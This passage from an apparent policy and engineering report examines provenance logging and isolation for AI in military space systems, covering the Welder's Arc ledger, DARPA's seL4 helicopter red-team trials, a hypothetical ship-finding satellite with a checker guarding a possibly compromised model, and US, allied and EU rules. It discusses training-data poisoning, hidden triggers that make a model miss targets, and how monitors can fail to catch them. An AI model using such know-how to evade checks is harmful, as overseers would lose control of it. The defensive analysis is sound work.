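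Three of the paper's six authors work for Space Protocol. Among the others, Harvey Reed of MITRE co-wrote the NIST framework, and Greg Furlich of the University of Colorado contributed software to the lab. These authors know the system well but have an interest in its success. No outside group appears to have published a test of the system.

### Poisoning before the data reaches the ledger

Latif and colleagues write that the immutable record "prevents adversaries from poisoning historical training data". As with any stored hash, this holds only for changes made after the data was recorded.

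An adversary might be able to mislead the model without tampering with its data. Suppose a satellite makes an odd but harmless manoeuvre every week for six months. Telescopes observe it accurately, the ledger preserves the observations, and a model trained on them learns to treat the manoeuvre as normal. If the satellite begins an attack with the same manoeuvre in the seventh month, the model could miss it even though every hash and signature is valid.

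The surrogate model has a similar weakness because it learns what is normal from past results. If a supplier's program contained a hidden fault throughout the six months, the surrogate would learn the faulty results as normal.

Test cases from another source would be a better defence, because an attacker would have to corrupt them as well as the training data. The developers propose separate validators that would check programs against selected cases, such as past collisions and simulated hostile manoeuvres, but they report no results for this part of the design.

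As with telemetry, the records would still help engineers find every result that depended on false data and exclude it from retraining. Engineers need to keep a permanent list of these exclusions because the false entries stay on the ledger.

### Blockchain or witnessed log?

A blockchain may add little to Welder's Arc, because one authority runs the system. The Space Force decides who may take part, and its operators act on the alerts. A signed log with an outside witness would also expose deleted or rewritten messages, without requiring several organisations to agree on every entry.

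The developers justify using a shared ledger on the grounds that the parties have reasons to distrust each other. After a false alarm, for example, each supplier would prefer that another company's program be at fault. On a shared ledger, no single participant can rewrite the history, everyone sees the same order of events, and a regulator can check a message without trusting the message bus operator.

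The distrust is plausible. Kane says the lab had awarded more than 75 software subscriptions by April 2025, so a company's record of errors could affect its income. The Space Force might also want to hide its own mistakes. But the developers compare their blockchain only with Kafka, and a witnessed log offers much the same three benefits.

One remaining difference from a blockchain is that a log's operator can refuse to add an entry. For example, the Space Force might wrongly ignore a company's warning and then leave it out of the log. On a blockchain, another member could submit the warning. With a log, the company could send the hash of its signed warning directly to the witness, so that it could later prove the warning existed at that time.

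Even the blockchain's advantage depends on who runs its nodes, the computers that maintain it, and the paper does not name the operators. Many permissioned blockchains are reliable only while fewer than a third of their nodes are dishonest. Such a blockchain with four nodes can tolerate one dishonest node, so a company that controlled two could undermine it.

A supplier could follow NIST's framework with ordinary signed logs, so the framework is not a decisive reason to choose a blockchain. The project started as a demonstration of blockchain-related technology, according to Industrial Cyber's *NCCoE unveils final project description for manufacturing supply chain traceability*. The project's web page, NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, now describes the framework as technology-neutral, and the final version needs no central store of records.

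A witnessed log seems sufficient for a system under one military command. The case for a blockchain is stronger in civil space traffic, another use that Latif and colleagues propose. The operators of two satellites that nearly collide may be in different countries and may not accept any common authority as the keeper of the log.

### Welder's Arc after the move to Kronos

In April 2025 the lab planned to show its tools working together automatically by the end of the year. Around the end of September, the Space Force began moving the lab under Kronos, its programme to modernise software for space command, battle management and intelligence. Operators at the National Space Defense Center and elsewhere already use Kronos. Lieutenant Colonel Collin Greiser, who manages the Space Force's advanced battle management work, said that unless a tool reaches an established programme, "it just doesn't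 matter to me or the warfighters", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Wants to Get Battle Management Tools from Lab to Operations Faster*.

The lab paused its accelerator, in which companies develop their tools over three-month rounds, after the round that ended in March 2026. Aerospace America reported in May that existing participants could still work on their projects and that a new round would start no earlier than the summer. The Space Force announced a second lab, at the University of Texas at Austin, for early research, supported by a $9.27 million state grant. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force, UT Austin Open BMC3I TAP Lab Texas* reports that the Colorado lab will develop selected projects further and help bring them into use, but does not mention Welder's Arc or confirm that a new round has begun.

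The Space Force has also ordered other prototypes for Kronos. In April 2026 it awarded $1.43 million to Leidos and about $500,000 to MapLarge for space intelligence tools, according to *SSC Awards Kronos Space Intelligence Prototype Contracts to Leidos, MapLarge* (Smith, 2026). In July Raft (2026), a defence technology company, announced that it would build a prototype battle management system for Kronos. The system will use Raft's own data platform and teams of AI agents to plan operations and adjust the plans as events unfold. This partly overlaps with what Welder's Arc does, but the announcement does not mention Welder's Arc or traceX, and it does not describe how the system will record provenance.

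There is no public sign that Kronos has adopted Welder's Arc as a whole. It may be more likely to adopt individual tools, since the lab had already put several on classified systems by April 2025. But a tool moved to Kronos on its own would no longer use the Welder's Arc message bus, and its results would remain traceable only if Kronos used compatible headers.

Greiser's team is considering an unclassified environment from which developers could transfer finished tools to Kronos with one click. The Space Force could accept only tools that record each message's ID, parents and hash, with or without a blockchain. If these were added later, each company would have to change a program that operators already rely on.

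## Isolating AI components and protecting the recorder by design

Message headers and logs are only as reliable as the computer that writes them. If an AI model and the recorder share memory, an intruder who takes over the model can stop the recorder or change an entry before it is signed. Engineers can prevent this by separating the two programs at the lowest level of the software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in February 2017 by letting hackers attack a helicopter in flight.

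### The Little Bird trials

The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly itself or carry a pilot. A flight computer controlled the aircraft, and a mission computer handled the camera and the link to the ground. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into the original software and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) write in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the break-in took less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

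DARPA's programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), rebuilt the software around seL4. This is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work, in steps that *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* sets out:

1. They ran the old mission software unchanged inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
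2. They split the software into partitions, each with its own memory, and allowed only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote critical parts, such as communication and encryption, in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors.
4. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own partition and assumed that attackers could break into it.

The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had proved correct. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because outside messages could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

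DARPA's case study *HACMS* reports that the red team, which had the design documents, source code and finished programs, spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. DARPA then gave the team full control of the camera's partition, as if they had already broken into it, and they could not get out of it. Two further attacks took place in flight.

| Way in | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rigged device in the USB socket that normally held the data-logging drive | Spread from the logging software and disable the camera | Failed |
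| Malicious code in the camera software | Change the route and enter simulated forbidden airspace | Failed |

(DARPA puts two test pilots at the controls, while *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched them.)

The USB attack came in through the logging equipment, so designers have to protect the aircraft from its recorder as well as protecting the recorder itself.

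These trials are strong evidence because the red team knew the system thoroughly and started with access that a real attacker would have had to gain. But the security requirements gave no protection against stolen credentials. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, so an attacker with that user's credentials could do the same. Jamming could still cut the radio link. The red team concluded that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack".

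### What the proofs cover and assume

A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a device or a channel only if it holds a capability, a token that it cannot forge. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists what computer-checked proofs establish about the kernel:

- **Functional correctness:** the C code does exactly what its specification says.
- **Binary correctness:** the machine code matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler.
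- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data unless the access rules allow it.
- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn another's data without permission.
- **Availability:** a program cannot interfere with another's resources.
- **Initialisation:** the system starts with the access rules its designer specified.

Some versions of seL4 lack some of the proofs. The seL4 Foundation knows of no functional defect since 2009 in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, but developers have found defects in unverified code, including the multicore version.

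The proofs also depend on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. Several are harder to meet on a satellite.

| Assumption | Difficulty on a satellite |
|---|---|
| The hardware works correctly | Cosmic rays can change bits in memory |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | AI accelerators and cameras often have such access |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code and 340 lines of assembly code are correct | The boot code runs again whenever the satellite restarts after a fault |
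| No secrets leak through timing (confidentiality only) | A program might infer another's activity from small delays |

A satellite therefore still needs radiation-resistant chips and error-correcting memory. It also needs guaranteed processor time for flight control. A real-time version of seL4 provides that guarantee, but its proof was still in progress in January 2025, according to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025).

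### From the helicopter to spacecraft

In DARPA's current PROVERS programme, the aerospace company Collins ran its autonomy software for teams of drones on seL4. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the software ran unmodified in a virtual machine and completed a surveillance mission with a real processor board and simulated aircraft. Two of its programs did not fit on a single core and ran outside seL4, because support for several cores was unfinished. This gap matters because AI software often needs several cores. In June 2025 the US Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for a roughly two-year trial of DARPA's verification tools, according to *Accelerating cyber resilience* (DARPA, 2025).

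Spacecraft could benefit more, because many have little internal separation. *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) examines NASA's core Flight System, which more than 40 missions have used. All its programs share one memory space, and any of them can restart another or reset the spacecraft's clock. The system loads programs without checking their signatures or origin, and messages do not reliably identify their sender. A malicious camera program on such a spacecraft could stop a recorder, overwrite its entries or falsify their times.

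MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory have built an alternative on seL4 called Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software (CHSS). *Holding the High Ground* (Skowyra, Mergendahl and Khazan, 2023) describes a test with the flight software of an existing Space Force mission for space domain awareness. The software ran on a real flight computer connected to a simulated satellite, met its timing requirements and caused no safety violations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), by September 2026 the engineering company DornerWorks was developing a virtual machine for CHSS so that operators could move old flight software to CHSS one program at a time.

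There is no public sign that CHSS has flown in orbit. DARPA says it has applied HACMS tools to satellites but gives no details. CSIRO's *Securing outer space with seL4* describes a small attitude control program to steady and point a research satellite in the QB50 project.

### A satellite with a model on board

In this hypothetical design, a satellite has a wide-angle camera and a telescope. An AI model searches the wide-angle images for ships and can send the flight software a request to turn the satellite so that the telescope can take a closer picture.

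```
camera ---> model ---> checker <--> flight control ---> wheels
   |          |           |               |
   +----------+-----+-----+---------------+
                    |
                    v
                recorder ---> signing chip, storage, radio
```

Each component named to the left of the wheels has its own partition, as does the recorder. An arrow between partitions represents a region of memory that the sender can write to and the receiver can only read. The double arrow represents two such regions, one for approved requests and one for flight control's reports on battery charge and direction. Orders from the ground reach flight control by another route, through a partition that checks their signatures.

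**The recorder** reads a separate buffer for each partition. The partition numbers its entries so that a gap reveals any loss. It overwrites the oldest entries when the buffer is full and never waits for a reply, so flight control carries on if the recorder crashes. This addresses the fear of disruption that led US commanders to leave recorders off their Patriots. At one 500-byte entry a second, a 64-kilobyte buffer holds about two minutes of entries, which gives the recorder enough time to restart.

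Separate buffers also let the recorder identify the sender, because the kernel prevents the model from writing to flight control's buffer. The camera partition records the hash of each image, and the checker records each request. An intruder in the model's partition can falsify the model's scores, but cannot change the records of what the model received and requested. The recorder has to copy each entry into its own memory before hashing it, or the sender could change the entry between the two steps.

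The kernel's integrity proof covers what can write to which memory. It does not rule out information leaking back from the recorder through small differences in timing. According to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts, researchers at UNSW Sydney are still working on a proof that rules out such leaks.

**The signing chip** holds the secret key and signs the log's root hashes, but never releases the key. Only the recorder can use the chip. An intruder who took over the recorder could get false entries signed, but could not extract the key. The chip also includes a counter in each signature, so a forged replacement for last week's root would carry the wrong number.

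**The checker** accepts requests in one fixed format and applies a few rules:

- The turn is at most 30 degrees.
- The telescope stays at least 40 degrees from the Sun.
- The battery is at least 60 per cent full.
- The model has made fewer than four turns in this orbit.

Suppose the model requests its third turn of the orbit, by 24 degrees, with the battery at 71 per cent. The checker approves the request if the telescope would pass 52 degrees from the Sun, but rejects it and records the reason if the telescope would pass at 35 degrees. The checker must get the battery and direction figures from flight control, since a compromised model could supply false ones.

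Engineers can prove properties of a checker this small. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) presents a validator, designed to run on seL4, with a proof that it accepts exactly the requests its policy allows. Operators can change the policy without repeating the proof. The validator would suit fixed limits, but the Sun rule needs geometry and would probably require its own code and proof.

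### When the model's partition fails or an intruder takes it over

In CHSS, if the model crashes, the satellite can restart its partition while the others continue. Each module regularly signals that it is healthy, and a missing signal or forbidden action triggers a restart. If restarts don't help, the system reboots and, as a last resort, loads a separate safe-mode image that shares no code with the main one. This image keeps the satellite safe while it waits for an update from the ground.

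A restart removes a temporary fault, but not malicious code in the program file. It also wipes the partition's memory, which may contain the best evidence of what went wrong. The recorder should therefore save at least part of that memory before the restart, if it has room.

An intruder in the model's partition would have several options:

| Attempt | Response | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Write to flight control's memory | The kernel refuses | None |
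| Request a turn towards the Sun | The checker rejects and records it | None |
| Request four permitted but useless turns | The checker approves them | The telescope photographs empty sea |
| Use the AI accelerator to overwrite other partitions | Depends on the hardware | Loss of the satellite |

The last case is the most serious because an accelerator that can write directly to memory can bypass the kernel. The processor therefore needs a hardware unit, called an IOMMU, that restricts each device to its own memory. Running the model on a separate computer with a narrow link to the rest of the system may be safer. *Towards Employing FPGA and ASIP Acceleration to Enable Onboard AI/ML* (2025) proposes a similar design for reliability, in which a space-grade processor supervises commercial AI chips and protects the satellite's data if they fail.

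Even then, the other partitions have to handle bad input safely. McAmis, Willison and colleagues showed that malicious peripherals can cause trouble for satellites that use NASA's core Flight System.

### Checking the model before launch

A partition isolates whichever model file is loaded into it, so the file needs separate protection. The contractor that trained the model can sign a list of hashes covering the weights, the label names and the settings used to prepare each image. The list includes the settings because a change in brightness scaling could alter the model's answers without changing its weights. A loader outside the model's partition checks the signature and rejects version numbers lower than the current one, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

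Operators sometimes have good reason to return to an older version of spacecraft software. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. Under its sample requirements for returning to an older version, operators would keep at least two earlier versions of all spacecraft software on the ground, and two people would have to authorise any change to the spacecraft's configuration.

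For provenance tracking, SPARTA recommends recording the supplier, inspection date and hash of each library, operating-system patch and FPGA bitstream (the file that configures a programmable chip). The record would go into a secure ledger, such as a signed software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. If a fault appears in orbit, engineers can trace it to a supplier's batch or a particular version of the code.

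For the ship-finding satellite, the list might include these items:

| Item | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Model 4.1 | Hashes of the weights and training set, and the earlier model it started from |
| Image-processing library | Supplier, version and hash |
| Accelerator's bitstream | Supplier, inspection date and hash |
| Camera board | Supplier, batch, serial number and inspection date |

A hash cannot identify a circuit board, so the last entry depends on physical inspection. This weakness matters because commercial off-the-shelf components in small satellites often lack robust assurance (Vanlyssel, Sobrados et al., 2025, *SpyChain*).

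SPARTA's sample requirements also prohibit executable files supplied without source code and with little or no warranty. A model's weights are as hard to inspect as those files. The closest equivalent to source code for a model is its training data and training program, and an operator could require the contractor to hand over both.

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software is running on a machine. On this satellite it could work as follows:

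1. Permanent code in a chip hashes the boot program before starting it and stores *R₁* = *H*(0, boot program) in a protected register.
2. The boot program hashes the kernel, and the register becomes *R₂* = *H*(*R₁*, kernel).
3. The boot program then adds the partition layout, giving *R₃* = *H*(*R₂*, layout), and starts the kernel.
4. The ground station sends a random number. The chip signs *R₃* together with that number.
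5. The ground station checks the signature and compares *R₃* with the value it expects.

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so an altered boot program can't remove its own hash. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. A second register could hold the model's hash, so a new model would not change *R₃*.

The hashes describe the software at the moment of loading. An intruder who later breaks into a running program does not change them.

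### The costs

In 2025, the US research institute SwRI tested a system on seL4 with separate partitions for navigation, command handling and payload. The extra delay was small, and processor use fell. But each partition ran its own copy of Linux, so the system needed more memory.

*Porting NASA core Flight System to Magnetite on seL4* (Furgala, 2025) compares Magnetite, the operating system beneath CHSS, with real-time Linux. In the 2022 tests, switching between processes took 498 processor cycles on Magnetite and 4,816 on Linux. Locks stop two programs from using the same resource at once. Acquiring a free lock took 6,301 cycles on Magnetite, or about 9 microseconds at 667 megahertz, compared with 217 cycles on Linux. That delay would matter in a program that takes thousands of locks a second, but not for a satellite that needs 48 seconds for a turn.

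Power may be a tighter limit. *Securing Edge & Physical AI* (2026) projects that some programmable chips could run quantum-resistant cryptography fast enough on less than 10 watts. A small satellite with only 20 watts in total could not run such a chip continuously in its recorder.

Signatures also take up bandwidth. Four ten-minute contacts a day at 1 megabit per second carry 300 megabytes. One 500-byte log entry per second adds up to 43 megabytes a day, or 14 per cent of that capacity. traceX uses ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant method that produces 3,309-byte signatures. Signing every entry with it would add 286 megabytes a day, while signing one root hash a minute would add only 5 megabytes.

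Uploads are often slower. At 10 kilobits per second, uploading an 80-megabyte system image, about the size of Little Bird's original mission software, would take 27 days of such contacts. Furgala therefore argues against seL4 systems with fixed partitions, which need a new image whenever the layout changes. Magnetite lets operators add and remove programs while it runs.

Verification also takes a lot of labour. Furgala (2023) estimates that proving seL4's roughly 9,000 lines of code took 30 person-years. At that rate, Little Bird's original 87,000 lines of mission software would have taken 290 person-years. Proving only the kernel and a small checker is far more practical, and AI tools are now reducing the effort. Moving existing software to seL4 also takes time. Furgala, Jero and colleagues needed more than a year to get NASA's system running on it, as described in *Porting NASA's core Flight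 System to the Formally Verified seL4 Microkernel*.

Certification can delay every later change. According to DARPA, testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, whereas SPARTA suggests releasing security updates at least every 90 days. Isolation could help, because operators could replace the model without retesting flight control. But the authority that approves the satellite would have to accept the kernel's proof as evidence. According to a panel description in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts, authorities will not require formal verification until it matures, and companies will not invest in it until authorities require it.

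### A proved kernel and a wrong answer

The model can give a wrong answer even if every other part of the design works. Proving a program correct requires an exact specification, and nobody has written one for what a ship looks like in every image. If the model mistakes a wooden decoy for a warship, the checker will approve the turn and the recorder will accurately log the wrong identification.

Missed ships are harder to notice. A poisoned model that ignores one type of ship sends no request, so there is nothing for the checker to reject. To find such errors, the satellite could send down a random sample of the images in which the model reported nothing. Suppose analysts examine 100 of them a day:

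- If 2 per cent contain a missed ship, the chance of finding at least one that day is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent.
- If a trigger hides a ship in one image in 10,000, the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 1 per cent.

Sampling is therefore good at finding a generally poor model but bad at finding a rare trigger. At 1 megabyte per image, it would also use a third of the radio link's capacity. Another check is to compare the model's results with the positions that many merchant ships report by radio. This would reveal some merchant ships that the model missed and use little bandwidth, but a warship can switch its transmitter off.

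## What US law, allied guidance and European law require

In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. The advice recommends signed provenance records in some detail. The US defence law that followed seven months later mentions auditing and monitoring but does not specify which records to keep. The European Union requires automatic logs only for certain civilian systems.

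### The joint guidance of 2025

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security centres of the other three countries issued *AI Data Security* (2025). The advice is voluntary. In announcing it, the NSA (2025) said that defence organisations "are encouraged" to adopt the practices, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* uses the same phrase.

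The guidance covers three risks:

- **The data supply chain.** Data or models from outside may already contain errors or poison, and a model built on a compromised model may inherit the problem.
- **Maliciously modified data.** Someone deliberately alters training data, or the descriptions attached to it.
- **Data drift.** The data that a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. This can happen for a reason as dull as a supplier switching from miles to kilometres.

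It recommends ten measures:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Check hashes when storing or moving data.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Keep it on certified storage devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
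10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Encryption and secure erasure mainly keep data secret. For provenance, the most useful advice is to log the path that data takes through an AI system and to keep the history in a signed database that accepts only additions. The owner signs the original version, and whoever changes it later signs the change. A permanently cropped or resized image goes in as a new entry, with a note of what changed. For the invented 2021 training set behind model 3.2, the ledger might begin like this:

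| Entry | Content | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of the original 50,000 images and labels | The contractor that collected them |
| 2 | 120 labels changed from "rocket body" to "ballistic missile" | The analyst who changed them |
| 3 | All images resized, with the hash of the program used | The engineer who ran the program |

If model 3.2 later mistakes rocket bodies for missiles, an investigator can find entry 2 and ask the analyst about it. The guidance also recommends verifying the database's certificate at each training run. If the check fails, the operator should stop training and audit the whole database.

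The guidance says such a ledger helps ensure "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". A signature alone doesn't achieve that, because the key's holder could still sign two different ledgers. None of the ten measures calls for an outside witness. The agencies also accept that operators may need to delete old material. An operator could delete the images but keep their hashes and the reason for the deletion to explain the gap.

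For models from outside suppliers, the agencies want developers to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. A supplier that never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign this. The agencies add that suppliers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works.

Two other recommendations look weak. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, but extra clean data made little difference in language-model experiments that Souly and colleagues published after the guidance. The other is a rule of thumb that gradual changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack, but a hidden trigger would cause neither kind of change.

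### What Sections 1512 and 1513 cover

Congress included AI security requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a Pentagon-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a framework for securing the AI systems the Pentagon buys, and contractors will have to follow that framework. The table shows the wording most closely related to provenance and logging.

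| Subject | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | "Standards for governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring" | No mention |
| Monitoring | The same phrase | "continuous monitoring" |
| Data poisoning | No mention, though it lists "model tampering" and "supply chain attacks" | "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" |
| Incidents | No mention | "incident reporting procedures" |
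| Development data | No mention | The technology covered includes "data used in the development of such system" |
| Provenance record or log format | No mention | No mention |

A Pentagon policy could comply with Section 1512 by requiring a yearly audit of each AI system, without specifying what the system must record for the auditors. The auditing standards also have a narrow purpose, which is to protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The record behind the Minab strike was outdated, but nobody had corrupted or manipulated it.

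Section 1513 comes closer to covering provenance because its definition of an AI system includes training data, along with source code and model weights. A contractor could therefore have to protect a training set as carefully as the model. But the definition does not mention the data a system receives in operation, such as a target database or a radar track.

It is also unclear which models would get the strongest protection. One paragraph ties security to the harm that theft or tampering could do. Another gives priority to "the most highly capable" systems, those of most interest to attackers. A large language model would meet both criteria, but a small model that labels missile tracks might meet only the first, even though tampering with its labels could do more damage than tampering with a chatbot.

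Section 1513 could still lead to a logging requirement, because it directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series of publications. That series includes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. One control requires audit records to show what happened, when and where it happened, the outcome and who was involved. Another covers the provenance of components and their data, but NIST does not include it in any of the catalogue's standard baselines, so the Pentagon would have to choose to add it.

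In Section 1513, Congress requires the defense secretary to weigh the benefits of any new security requirement against how much it would slow AI development. The section sets a date for a progress update on the framework, but not for finishing it.

### Two deadlines in 2026

The 180-day deadline for the Section 1512 policy was 16 June 2026, and the Pentagon had to send Congress a report on its AI security practices and their gaps by 31 August. There is no public sign that either document appeared. About three weeks before the August deadline, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still due. The lack of a public report is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the report goes to the two armed services committees and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

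The Pentagon may have merged the policy into other work. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including "implementation and reporting requirements", and 120 days, until 3 October, to draft a strategy for baseline security practices. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the rules may be in force but secret.

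One new public rule, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September, requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must keep these records in an evidence package similar to a software bill of materials. Companies that supply AI coding tools must let designated authorities audit and monitor how the tools are used. If an AI assistant helped to write a radar's tracking program, the team should record the assistant's name and version. But the rule concerns AI as a programmer's tool, and it does not obviously require a record of the images used to build a missile-classification model or a log of the labels the model assigns.

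Enforcement against contractors has also become less certain. Section 1513's framework is meant to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which contractors demonstrate their security. The law firm's alert *CMMC for AI?* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) predicted that the AI rules would reach companies through that scheme and the Pentagon's procurement regulations. According to the Washington Examiner article, the Pentagon on 13 July suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to begin in November. The Pentagon could still bind contractors by changing its procurement regulations, without the certification scheme.

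### The fiscal 2027 bill and incident reporting

Congress could specify the missing records in the next NDAA, but it had not passed the bill by mid-November. The House approved its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days before the House vote. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. The work would then start again under Democratic committee leaders. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the Pentagon's funding to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

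The law's content is also undecided. The Senate committee's version includes rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two bills and finds the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate more inclined to demand reports. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, still argued for "robust guardrails" in the final law.

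The only settled text on incident reporting is Section 1513's instruction that the framework cover "procedures". A separate bipartisan Senate bill would require the defense secretary to issue voluntary guidance and create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The presidential memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include malfunctions, attacks and unintended loss of performance, but its published text never uses the term again, though the classified annex may.

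The definition of an incident would matter more than the reporting deadline. A definition limited to break-ins would have excluded the Patriot's clock error and the false warnings of 1980, since nobody attacked either system. If the definition covered only deaths or damage, it would exclude the small errors that NORAD failed to record before June 1980. A useful rule would cover any wrong output that reached someone with authority to act on it, and require the operator to preserve the log from that moment.

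### Directive 3000.09 and traceable weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is older and in some ways more specific than the statutes. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It also repeats the department's five ethical principles for AI. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel must understand how the AI works, with the help of "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

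These phrases cover training data as well as software. The directive leaves others to decide what a record must contain, how long it must be kept, and whether it must reveal later changes. "Relevant personnel" need not include anyone outside the programme.

Several provisions become more concrete once a weapon nears service:

- Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, three senior officials check that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs".
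- The Pentagon's chief weapons tester sets standards for collecting data after that. A log format could be part of those standards.
- Developers have to retest software after changes.
- If new algorithms take a weapon substantially outside its earlier approval, it needs a fresh review.

The last two rules depend on a reliable record of model versions, because an official who doesn't know the model changed won't order a test.

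The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human action. It exempts some autonomous weapons from senior approval, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden mass attack. A homeland shield that reacts in milliseconds would not easily qualify for this exemption, because it is not local and an operator would have no time to stop an engagement. It would probably need senior approval before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* (U.S. Congress) deals with notifying Congress of such waivers.

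Many systems that inform decisions are outside the directive because it does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". Software that identifies or ranks targets is covered if it is part of a weapon. It is less clear whether the directive covers a planning platform such as Maven, whose users send orders to separate weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system. That would bring the data feeding the chain under the auditing principle, but it would also subject much ordinary planning software to weapons rules. A narrower rule could cover only software whose output can add a place to a target list.

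The 2023 text may change, because the June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and there is still no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update.

In October GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so not knowing may have reflected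 that rather than negligence. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole portfolio.

The office that teaches staff about those guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon told GAO it was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials in the survey had asked for more access to such expertise. GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that the guidelines come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

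### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 10 requires providers to manage information about how they collected their training data and where it came from.

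For most systems the Act does not list the fields of a log. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watch list. Its log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Much the same fields would have helped investigators at Minab, who needed to know which database the label came from and who had checked it. But Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

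If a product has both civilian and military customers and its civilian use is high-risk under the EU AI Act, the supplier has to build the logging function for the civilian market. A defence ministry could buy the same product with the function included, but the Act would not require the ministry to switch it on. Many space products would not count as high-risk even in civilian use, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not name spacecraft. A telemetry forecasting model would probably qualify only if it were a safety component of something on the list, such as critical digital infrastructure.

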